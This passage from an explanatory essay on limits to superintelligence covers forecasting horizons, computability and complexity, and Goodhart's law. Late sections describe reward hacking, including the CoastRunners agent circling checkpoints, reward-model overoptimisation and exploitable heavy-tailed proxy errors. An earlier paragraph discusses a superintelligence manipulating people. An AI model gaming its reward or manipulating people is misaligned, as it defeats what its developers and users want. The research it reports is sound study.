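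Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run the weather backwards. They could reconstruct the weather up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts. Physics-based simulations fail almost at once when run backwards, because friction and mixing erase the details they would need to recover. The networks' ability to run backwards at all is further evidence that they have learned a smoother system.

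Vonich and Hakim have since weakened their claim. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they kept the starting state fixed and adjusted a small set of GraphCast's internal parameters to fit each stretch of weather. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. A good fit therefore doesn't show whether the procedure has corrected the data or compensated for flaws in the model. When they accepted only changes to the starting state that also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts, GraphCast's error reduction fell from 79% to 31%. They now say that overfitting makes it uncertain whether we can infer anything about the atmosphere's true limit from the 30-day result.

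Someone who already knows the outcome can make a smoothed model follow the real weather for a month, but nobody has shown that a forecaster without that knowledge could do the same. So the best estimate of the limit for day-to-day weather remains roughly two to three weeks, although the exact value is uncertain and depends on the region and the size of the weather pattern.

Weather forecasting also shows why claims of impossibility call for caution. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, an earlier estimate put the data needed to forecast from past records alone at about 10³⁰ years. AI models trained on about 40 years of data now outperform the best physics-based models on many measures. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day that closely matched today. Neural networks don't work that way, so the limit didn't apply to them.

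### Predicting people's lives

Nobody has equations that would give a prediction horizon for human lives, so researchers have to measure how well predictions do. The largest test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The challenge used a study that had followed several thousand American children since their birth around 2000. 160 teams of researchers received almost 13,000 pieces of information on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household had suffered eviction or material hardship, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training.

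The teams trained their models on the true outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers held back the rest for scoring. A score of 0 meant a model did no better than guessing the average for everyone, and 1 meant perfect prediction. The best models scored about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple statistical model with only four inputs, chosen by a specialist, did almost as well.

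The choice of method also mattered little. Different teams tended to make large errors on the same families, which suggests that the data lacked the information needed to predict them. Irreducible error is the error that would remain even with the best possible predictor using the same information. Lundberg and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed members of 40 of the families to find its sources. Some causes, such as a relative's death, arose after the last survey. Others were already present, but the survey had not asked about them or had measured them poorly. The researchers distinguish irreducible error from learning error, which arises when a model has too few examples to find the right pattern. With about 2,100 families to learn from and 13,000 possible inputs, learning error was probably also considerable.

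More families would reduce the learning error, and better surveys would let a model predict some of what is now irreducible error, but neither would reveal a future accident. The low scores therefore set a limit for that dataset. Nobody knows how much higher the limit would be for a system that could read every message a family sends.

Martin and colleagues (2016) tried to estimate such a limit in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*. Their best models, which used extensive data on Twitter posts, their authors and the authors' past success, explained less than half of the variation in how widely the posts spread. The researchers then simulated posts spreading through a network, where they could give the predictor perfect knowledge. Predictions could be much more accurate in the simulation, but only if all the posts were of similar quality and the predictor knew that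 quality exactly. Small errors in judging quality substantially reduced the best possible accuracy, because early chance events determine which posts reach well-connected users.

Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos inside the brain also makes some behaviour impossible to predict. Single neurons and small neural networks can behave chaotically, but Heninger and Johnson say it is an open question whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty enough to change what a person does.

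### How AI forecasters compare

AI systems can now compete with skilled people at forecasting political and economic events. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, a system built by the British start-up Mantic finished eighth, ahead of most human entrants.

A ranking of forecasters does not show how close the leaders are to the best possible forecast. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know today, an event has a 70% chance of happening. Forecasting contests often penalize the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster says 70% and has an average penalty of 0.21, while someone who says 60% averages 0.22. This gap is so small that luck could easily reverse their order over a few dozen questions. If most questions were of this kind, even a superintelligence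 would win by a small margin. It would win by much more if it could find information that moved the probability close to 0 or 100%, but contests cannot show how often such information exists.

### Experiments that run in real time

When prediction fails, a system can try something and see what happens. Simulating the process saves time if the simulation runs faster than the process itself. AI weather models do this, and according to Chen and colleagues, they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based models. But they learned from records that took 40 years to collect.

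A simulation can replace an experiment only if it leaves out nothing that affects the result. Heninger and Johnson point out that chaos makes this harder. If a neuron amplifies the random motion of its molecules, a model that ignores the molecules will eventually get the neuron's behaviour wrong. If the model uses random numbers in place of the molecular noise, the simulated neuron will still behave like a typical one. That may be enough to study how brains work in general, but not to predict what a particular brain will do next week.

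Without an adequate simulation, researchers have to wait for the process to unfold, as in the trial of a drug meant to extend life. Enrolling 100 times as many patients would make the result about ten times more precise, but no faster to obtain. An early blood marker could shorten the trial, but researchers must first show that it predicts how long people live, which may also require a long study.

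Choosing experiments well still saves time, as it did with the blood samples. A project with five rounds, each taking a month of thought and a year in the laboratory, lasts 65 months. A system that thinks a million times faster still needs about 60 months to run the same five rounds. If it also designs better experiments and needs only two rounds, it finishes in about 24. Genewein and colleagues caution that even an AI far beyond the human level would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it could cure ageing or restore the climate. Both goals probably involve slow experiments.

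### Steering without detailed prediction

One reply to these limits is that an agent seldom needs a detailed forecast to get what it wants. Heninger notes that expert pinball players mostly avoid the chaotic part of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim, and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. Farmers who cannot predict next year's rain can plant drought-tolerant crops.

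An agent can also correct errors as they arise. Suppose a player could nudge the ball after every bounce and see its position to within a millimetre. The error would grow to about five millimetres by the next bounce, and the player would then correct it. The player could keep the ball among the disks indefinitely, with measurements ten million times coarser than the width of an atom. The information the player receives limits this kind of feedback control. Since each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by five, the player needs at least log₂5, or about 2.3, bits of new information per bounce.

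Chaos can even make a system easier to steer, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect later. An agent can use this only if it stays in contact with the system and knows its state well enough to choose the right push. Other agents that react quickly may also cancel a small push before it grows.

Heninger and Johnson argue that a superintelligence would find unpredictable people harder to manipulate because it could not foresee their responses. This is plausible for precise, long-term control of one person, but unpredictability offers less protection against cruder methods. A fraudster who writes to a million people does not need to know who will reply. If one in a thousand does, the fraudster has a thousand victims and can adapt to each one's answers.

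A small advantage in prediction can also make a large difference in a contest. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* concedes that a trader who sees five seconds further ahead than everyone else can dominate a market. It also estimates that a chess player who finds a better move only 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70% of games.

The prediction horizon matters most when an agent cannot correct its course after acting. If a plan depends on how a dozen governments will react to a surprise six months from now, greater intelligence may not make it reliable. A capable agent would probably recognise this and look for a plan it can adjust as the governments respond.

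## Do theorems about logic and computation limit intelligence?

Mathematicians have proved that there are several kinds of question that even a machine with perfect measurements of the world could not answer. The proofs hold for every possible design, so no change of hardware or algorithm can avoid these limits. But they may rule out very little that an intelligent system needs to do.

### Questions that no program can always answer

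In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. This task is called the halting problem. If someone had written a checker that could do it, a programmer could use the checker to build a second program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and runs the checker on whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If the checker's answer is "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs for ever", Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of the checker's answer, so the checker is wrong about at least one program.

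Kurt Gödel had proved a related result in 1931. Any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some statements about whole numbers with neither a proof nor a disproof. If the axioms prove only true statements, Gödel's result follows from Turing's theorem. A computer can generate every possible proof in turn, so if each statement of the form "this program stops" had a proof or a disproof, the computer could solve the halting problem by waiting for one to appear.

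Neither theorem prevents a system from settling particular cases. One example involves simple machines that read and write 0s and 1s on a tape, following a table with a fixed number of states. There are about 17 trillion such tables with five states. In 2024 an online collaboration finished proving that, among the five-state machines that start on a blank tape and eventually stop, the longest-running takes 47,176,870 steps. By contrast, researchers have built a machine with 745 states that stops only if the standard axioms of mathematics lead to a contradiction. If those axioms are consistent, the machine runs for ever, but nobody can prove this from them.

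Real computers have finite memory, which removes the logical obstacle but leaves a practical one. A machine with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states, so if it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps, it has repeated a state and will never stop. Someone could find out whether it stops by waiting, but with 300 bits of memory the wait could last 2×10⁹⁰ steps. A system that rewrites its own code can also avoid the problem by making only changes simple enough to verify.

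People are subject to the same theorems if a computer could in principle simulate a brain. Genewein and colleagues say it is widely accepted that computers can simulate every physical process, although the physicist Roger Penrose disagrees. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, and later Penrose, argued that people can see the truth of statements that cannot be proved from a given set of axioms, so human understanding must go beyond any program. The usual reply is that people can see that such a statement is true only if they know the axioms are consistent, and they have no infallible way to know that. Gottlob Frege, for example, spent years building mathematics on a set of axioms before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them.

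People show no sign of being able to solve the halting problem either. For example, a short program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halt if it found one. Mathematicians have wondered since 1742 whether such a number exists, and they could find out if they had a way to determine whether any given program halts. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect machines to stop improving near the human level.

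### A maximum that no computer reaches

The halting problem also prevents any computer from running AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. AIXI predicts by weighing every program that fits its observations so far, and some of those programs will run forever without producing another digit. Suppose that only two programs fit. A 10-bit program gives 1 as the next digit, while a 9-bit program, which has twice the weight, is still running after a million steps. The odds are two to one in favour of 0 if the 9-bit program eventually prints 0, but the prediction should be 1 if it never prints anything, and there is no general method for determining how long to wait.

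A computer can still get closer and closer to AIXI. Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms are guaranteed to improve as they receive more computing power. A simple method is to run every program up to a certain length for a fixed number of steps, then raise both limits. The maximum score is therefore a limit that a series of better machines could approach but never reach.

Brute-force search scales poorly because each extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs to try. A thousandfold increase in computing power therefore extends the search by at most ten bits, little more than one character of text. More efficient approximations exist, but how far they can go is an open question that the theorem does not settle.

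### Strong predictors must be complex

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proved in 2006 that a computable predictor must be complex to master complex sequences. He counted a predictor as successful on a sequence of 0s and 1s if it makes no mistakes after some point. A predictor that succeeds on every sequence that a program of at most n bits can generate must itself be at least about n bits long, even in its shortest form.

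The proof uses the same trick as Turing's. For any predictor, one can write a program that runs it and then outputs the opposite of each prediction. The predictor gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong. The new program consists of the predictor plus a short wrapper, so if the wrapper takes 100 bits, a 1,000-bit predictor fails on a sequence that a 1,100-bit program can generate.

Legg's second result is that any given set of axioms lets us prove the strength of predictors only up to some limit. Suppose a set of axioms allowed a proof that some predictor has strength one billion. A short program could search through all possible proofs until it found that one, then run the predictor it describes, so the program would itself be a predictor of that strength. It would need to contain only the axioms, a search procedure and the number one billion, which takes 30 bits to write, so it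 might fit into a few thousand bits. But a predictor of that strength has to be about a billion bits long, so no such proof can exist, even though such predictors do. Stronger axioms raise the limit but don't remove it.

The size requirement is easy to meet. Large AI models already take up trillions of bits, and a short learning algorithm can become a long predictor by storing what it learns from data. The second result would eventually stop an AI from upgrading itself if it required proof that each successor was a stronger general predictor before switching to it. An AI that relied on testing instead could keep upgrading.

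### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

In a 2008 paper, the physicist David Wolpert proved that any device that answers yes-or-no questions about the universe has some quantity it cannot infer, even with unlimited computing power. Such a device could be a computer or a person with a telescope. It can infer a quantity if, for every yes-or-no question about the quantity's value, someone can set up the device in a way that guarantees the right answer.

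No machine can give an answer that is the opposite of itself. Suppose a machine must display "yes" or "no" to answer the question "Will your display show 'no'?" Showing "yes" is wrong because the display doesn't show "no", and showing "no" is wrong because it does.

Wolpert also considered two devices whose settings people can choose independently. If the first is set to give the same answer as the second, and the second to give the opposite answer to the first, at least one must fail. A universe therefore can't contain two such devices that can each infer the other's answers. This means Laplace's all-knowing intelligence can't be part of the world it predicts, whether or not that world is chaotic.

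The theorem rules out guaranteed success on every question, but it does not determine how many questions a device gets wrong. Its examples of failure involve answers that affect their own truth, and forecasters can often handle these. Suppose a traffic service predicts the percentage of drivers who will use a bridge, and drivers avoid the bridge if they expect it to be busy, so that a forecast of x leads to a true figure of 90 − x/2. A forecast of 80 is wrong because only 50% of drivers then use the bridge, but a forecast of 60 is correct.

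### Why no free lunch says little about the real world

Wolpert is better known for the no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s, some of which he proved with William Macready. The search version applies to problems with finitely many possible solutions and finitely many possible scores. Any two search methods that never test the same solution twice do equally well on average over every possible assignment of scores to solutions. A similar theorem covers learning. People sometimes conclude that general intelligence is impossible because no method can be better than another overall.

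The result depends on treating every possible problem as equally likely. Suppose a sequence of 20 binary digits begins with 19 zeros. Two sequences start that way, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. If all sequences are equally likely, the 19 zeros give no reason to expect another, and no predictor can beat a coin toss.

In the real world, patterns tend to continue. Fewer than one in a thousand possible sequences of a given length can be compressed by more than ten bits, yet ordinary software can shrink a book to a fraction of its size. The Legg–Hutter score avoids the no-free-lunch theorem's conclusion by giving simple environments more weight. If the theorem ruled out superhuman intelligence, it would also rule out humans being more intelligent than worms, since worms do as well as humans when performance is averaged over all possible worlds.

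### Problems that take too long

Many problems have a method that always works but may take longer than the age of the universe. Computer scientists classify problems by how the time needed grows with input size. A yes-or-no problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves every case in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check within that kind of time limit.

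The travelling-salesman problem is in NP when the task is to decide whether a round trip through a list of cities exists within a given distance. Anyone can check a proposed route by adding up the distances. Finding a short enough route looks much harder, because 20 cities already allow 6×10¹⁶ round trips. Another problem in NP is 3-SAT, where the task is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list. Each condition involves at most three variables, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true".

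Both problems are NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for either would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

To see the difference between a power of n and an exponential, suppose that a computer can just manage problems of size 50 in a day, and that a new model is 1,000 times faster.

| Steps needed for size n | Old limit | New limit |
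|---|---|---|
| n | 50 | 50,000 |
| n² | 50 | 1,581 |
| n³ | 50 | 500 |
| 2ⁿ | 50 | 60 |

For the exponential problem, a computer a thousand times faster can handle inputs ten units larger. A better algorithm can help more than a faster machine. The best algorithms for 3-SAT before 2026 needed roughly 1.31ⁿ steps, and at that rate a computer a thousand times faster could handle 26 more variables.

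### Hard in the worst case, manageable in practice

An algorithm counts as fast in this theory only if it is fast on every input and always gives the exact answer. Real tasks seldom require both. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts how the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003, with a length of 855,597 units. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be more than 69 units shorter, a gap of less than a hundredth of one percent, which would be too small to matter to a delivery company. Proving that his route was the shortest possible took them until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by a single computer.

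The writer Gwern Branwen collects similar cases in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1.9 million cities around the world that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one. Software for problems like 3-SAT has exactly solved a planning task with 926,857 variables, far too many to search every combination. These successes depend on structure in the problems, which worst-case theory leaves out by design.

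Approximation has limits too. Suppose you want to divide the people in a network into two groups so that as many friendships as possible run between the groups. The best known fast algorithm guarantees at least 87.8% of the maximum. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee more. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the conjecture, with a computer check of its logic. The next day, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *Shtetl-Optimized* that no human seemed to have understood the proof yet. Even if the proof is correct, the limit applies to what an algorithm can guarantee for every network, and an algorithm may do much better on most networks.

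Computational hardness limits intelligence most in encryption, because designers choose problems whose typical cases are hard. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Lloyd's one-kilogram "ultimate laptop", testing one key per operation, would need about seven billion billion years to try them all. A superintelligence could not break a well-designed cipher by guessing, but it might not need to, because a cipher's mathematics is often among the least important factors in a system's security. Branwen points out that the US National Security Agency has intercepted computers in the post, tapped cables and obtained keys by legal order.

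### The fall of a conjectured limit

P ≠ NP leaves room for algorithms much faster than exhaustive search, so computer scientists have often relied on a stronger conjecture. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It holds that there is some constant ε greater than zero for which no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem with n variables in about 2^(εn) steps. If ε were 0.01, even the best algorithm's running time would, in the long run, at least double for roughly every 100 variables added.

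On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had found an algorithm that breaks this limit. Genewein and colleagues call the results "candidate refutations". According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new algorithms take

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, where O hides a constant factor. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so for any ε, however small, the algorithms eventually need fewer than 2^(εn) steps.

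Root.cz's Czech news report *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that OpenAI also wrote its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each logical step. The verified version has a slightly weaker time bound that still refutes the exponential time hypothesis. This check leaves little room for errors of reasoning, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Impagliazzo and Paturi told AFP, in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, that they are helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis.

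Specialists do not yet describe the result the same way. Brunner and colleagues treat the hypothesis as false, while *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) refers to "reported" algorithms. In early December, Eurasia Review still called them claims. The hypothesis is probably false, given two algorithms from separate companies and a successful machine check.

In practice, the new algorithms change almost nothing. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, a preprint written with the help of Anthropic's models, Majdoddin (2026) calculates how large a problem must be before the new algorithms are faster than older methods. In the easiest case, with as many conditions as variables, an improved version of Anthropic's algorithm is faster only above about 2⁴²⁰ conditions. That is roughly 10¹²⁶, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. For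 3-SAT in general, the number of variables at the estimated crossover is 2 to the power of 8.6 billion. Majdoddin also proves that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's could be faster than older methods on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

The loss to theory is larger but still limited. Hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis to show that other problems need a certain amount of time. The computer scientist Daniel Lokshtanov estimates that about 50 of his own papers could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Brunner and colleagues show that many of these results still hold in a slightly weaker form if computer scientists assume the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990 instead. The three conjectures differ in how fast they allow a 3-SAT algorithm to be.

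| Conjecture | What it rules out for 3-SAT | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | Any time that is a fixed power of n | Open |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | Exponents such as n^0.99 or n^0.5 | Open |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Any exponent that grows more slowly than n | Probably false |

The speed-up does not carry over to every hard problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several network problems for which it gives no faster algorithm, mostly because the solution has to form one connected piece. Expressing that requirement as a 3-SAT problem takes so many extra variables that the speed-up disappears.

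A limit that rests on a conjecture partly reflects what people have failed to find, so it may be less secure against a system that searches better than people do. But AI systems have also strengthened some conjectured limits. In November 2026, both companies released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. This means that no small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a certain function of a grid of numbers, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Another AI-written proof supports a conjecture that Aaronson made with Andris Ambainis in 2009. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, the proof rules out a class of quantum speed-ups that most experts already doubted.

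One of the claimed limits applies directly to today's AI, because neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices. The method taught in schools multiplies two n-by-n matrices in about n³ steps. OpenAI claims to have proved that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 2.25, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. If so, and ignoring constant factors, the best possible method for exactly multiplying two arbitrary 10,000-by-10,000 matrices needs 10⁹ steps instead of 10¹². This would be a paradigm limit on intelligence, since a system could approximate the product or use a design that multiplies fewer large matrices.

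### Does exponential difficulty stop self-improvement?

The technologist Ramez Naam uses computational complexity to argue against an intelligence explosion. He notes that many real problems become exponentially harder as they grow, and that designing a more intelligent mind may be one of them. Each improvement would then be smaller than the last, and a self-improving AI would level off.

A toy model shows how exponentially rising difficulty would slow self-improvement. Suppose that each extra unit of intelligence takes twice as much research as the one before, and that a system does research in proportion to its intelligence. If a system at level I needs 2^I/I years to gain the next unit, it needs two years at level 1, about a century at level 10, and 52,000 years at level 20. Intelligence never stops rising, so this isn't strictly a cap, but growth becomes so slow that the intelligence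 explosion effectively ends.

In the model, the system's hardware never improves, but Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If research speeds up at the same rate, the system gains about two units every year, because each fourfold increase offsets two doublings in difficulty. Davidson and colleagues estimated that better chips and more factories on Earth could increase computing power by about 11 orders of magnitude. That would allow about 37 units over 18 years. So exponential difficulty can turn an explosion into steady growth that lasts until computing power stops increasing.

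Branwen similarly objects that Naam's claim that returns converge holds for a fixed amount of computation, but that an AI could obtain more. Naam also suggests that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Branwen replies that the AI could copy itself to get a successor 100% as intelligent.

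His more important reply is that small advantages can have large effects. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and brains probably gain less from each additional neuron, yet only humans have transformed the planet. Some of the difference comes from language and accumulated culture, which brain size alone does not measure. In chess, Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading engine in 2016. The gap gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game and, if draws are ignored, about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. Draws are common at this level, but a moderate advantage in each game still becomes a much larger one over a match.

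Long plans magnify small differences in the same way. If a plan has 100 steps and any mistake makes it fail, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 37% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time succeeds in 90%. This also weakens Takahashi's argument that an AI would need vastly more computing power than its rivals to dominate them.

The value of a small advantage depends on the task. It matters most where many decisions add up, as in trading, logistics or war. It helps little against a 256-bit cipher, because searching a thousand times faster still leaves the chance of success close to zero. An AI system's advantage over opponents who use similar systems may also be much smaller than its advantage over unaided people.

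## When does optimising harder make decisions worse?

Exploring more options helps a system only if it can tell which are good. Its judgements contain errors, and the more options it compares, the more likely it is to choose one it has overrated. If these errors did more damage as the search became more thorough, further optimisation could eventually make the system's decisions worse.

### The optimiser's curse

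Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose that every option is truly worth 0 and that each estimate has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking option seems more valuable the more options there are:

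| Options compared | Average estimate for the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that also covers options of unequal value. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. The agent must therefore have overrated its choice by at least as much as it overrated the best option. The error for the best option averages zero, so the error for the chosen option averages zero or more.

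The curse weakens when the options' true values are further apart. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the one with the highest estimate is the best 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. If they are worth −3, 0 and 3, these figures become 98% and 0.07. (Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the original paper's much lower disappointment figures after finding an error in their simulation.) Errors that all the estimates share also do less damage. If an oil company misjudges how much oil a field holds, it misjudges every plan for developing the field in the same direction.

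A disappointing choice can still be the right one. An agent that picks the best-looking of 10,000 worthless options does no worse than if it had picked any other. But it can lose out when it compares that overrated favourite with something it has judged more accurately. If it turns down a guaranteed payoff of 2 for an option that seems worth 3.9 but is worth 0, it loses 2.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior beliefs about how valuable such options usually are. Suppose that true values and errors both vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Half of the variance in the estimates is then error, so an agent that uses Bayes' rule halves each estimate. The best-looking of 100 options has an average estimate of 3.5 before halving and an average true value of about 1.8. For 10,000 options, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7. The halved estimates are right on average,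 and searching through more options still leads to better choices.

Ben-Haim asks where the agent would get the probabilities this requires. One answer is to learn them from the options themselves, since how much the estimates vary beyond what error explains shows how much the true values vary. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proposes a model of this kind, which can discount some options more than others.

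### When the proxy and the goal part ways

A system can cause real harm when it optimises a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the example of an AI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The AI learned to circle endlessly, collecting rewards at checkpoints, instead of finishing the race.

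When optimising a proxy harder makes decisions worse, a common cause is that the proxy relies on a pattern that breaks down at the extremes. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a proxy might keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps the reader. Random noise in the proxy is not enough to cause such failures if the true values and the errors are independent and normally distributed. In that case, a higher proxy score still means a higher true value on average, although the true value rises by less than the score.

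### The first measured curves

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model optimises too hard for this proxy for human preferences. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised answers for the proxy's score and checked how the gold model rated them.

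They tested two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. Both methods shift the answers away from the model's original behaviour. The researchers measured this shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the probability of every answer stays the same and grows as once-rare answers become common. For best-of-n sampling it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 when n is 100.

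If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R closely follows

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are positive constants that depend on the method and the proxy. The score starts at 0, rises, and then falls. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = α/2β for best-of-n sampling and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The score falls back to its starting level at twice the peak distance in the first case and at about 2.7 times in the second.

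With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, the score would peak at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. It would return to its starting level at d = 5, or about 200 billion answers. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results well in experiments with up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. In a limited test, a language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion. The gold score peaked at nearly the same distance for both, so the more capable model did not overoptimise the proxy sooner.

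Gao and colleagues point out that the gold model is an imperfect stand-in for people. Their language models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and the curves might not hold for models that can. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem.

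### When the proxy is occasionally very wrong

The damage done by optimising a proxy depends partly on how often the proxy's errors are enormous. Normally distributed errors have light tails, so very large ones almost never occur. Heavy-tailed errors reach extreme values more often, as fortunes do. Two people with a combined height of four metres are probably both very tall, but if two people have a combined fortune of a billion pounds, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. Similarly, if a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, an extremely high score probably consists almost entirely of error.

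Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a version of this for errors independent of the true value. Suppose an agent accepts only options whose proxy score exceeds some threshold, and keeps raising the threshold. If true values have no upper bound and the errors have light enough tails, the average true value of the accepted options rises without limit. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, the average eventually falls back to that of an option picked at random.

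Developers often penalise KL divergence to keep a model close to its original behaviour, but this does not reliably protect against heavy-tailed errors in the proxy. A model could behave normally 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise give a useless answer that the proxy scores at a million. Its average score would rise by about 1,000, while its overall behaviour would hardly change.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, calculate how selective an agent can safely be when it ranks options by a proxy for its goal. Their rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors is that, if the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, narrowing the choice to less than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive. Safely choosing from the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. With normal errors, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 stays informative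 until the agent selects roughly the top one in 50 billion.

Both results assume that errors are independent of the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. If the true value and the error are both normally distributed and the true value varies more, optimisation keeps helping even when the two are correlated. But they also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors occur where the true value is lowest. Stricter selection then drives the true value towards its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. With independent errors, heavier tails are the more harmful ones, so the effect of selection depends on where large errors occur as well as how often.

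Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models. Most of the scores they sampled looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched deliberately for overrated text and found no scores high enough to exploit in the way described above. If this is typical, the declines that Gao and colleagues measured probably came from errors that depend on the kind of answer. But the proxies in future systems may have heavier tails.

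### Can anyone find the peak in advance?

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know beforehand where optimisation will start to do harm. Training never satisfies its objective perfectly, because models are limited in size, training data are finite, and training stops short of the best solution. The objective is also only a proxy, since nobody can write down everything that people want. To calculate a safe level of optimisation, developers would need to know how the gap between the proxy and the goal changes at the extremes, which would require the exact description of the goal that they lack.

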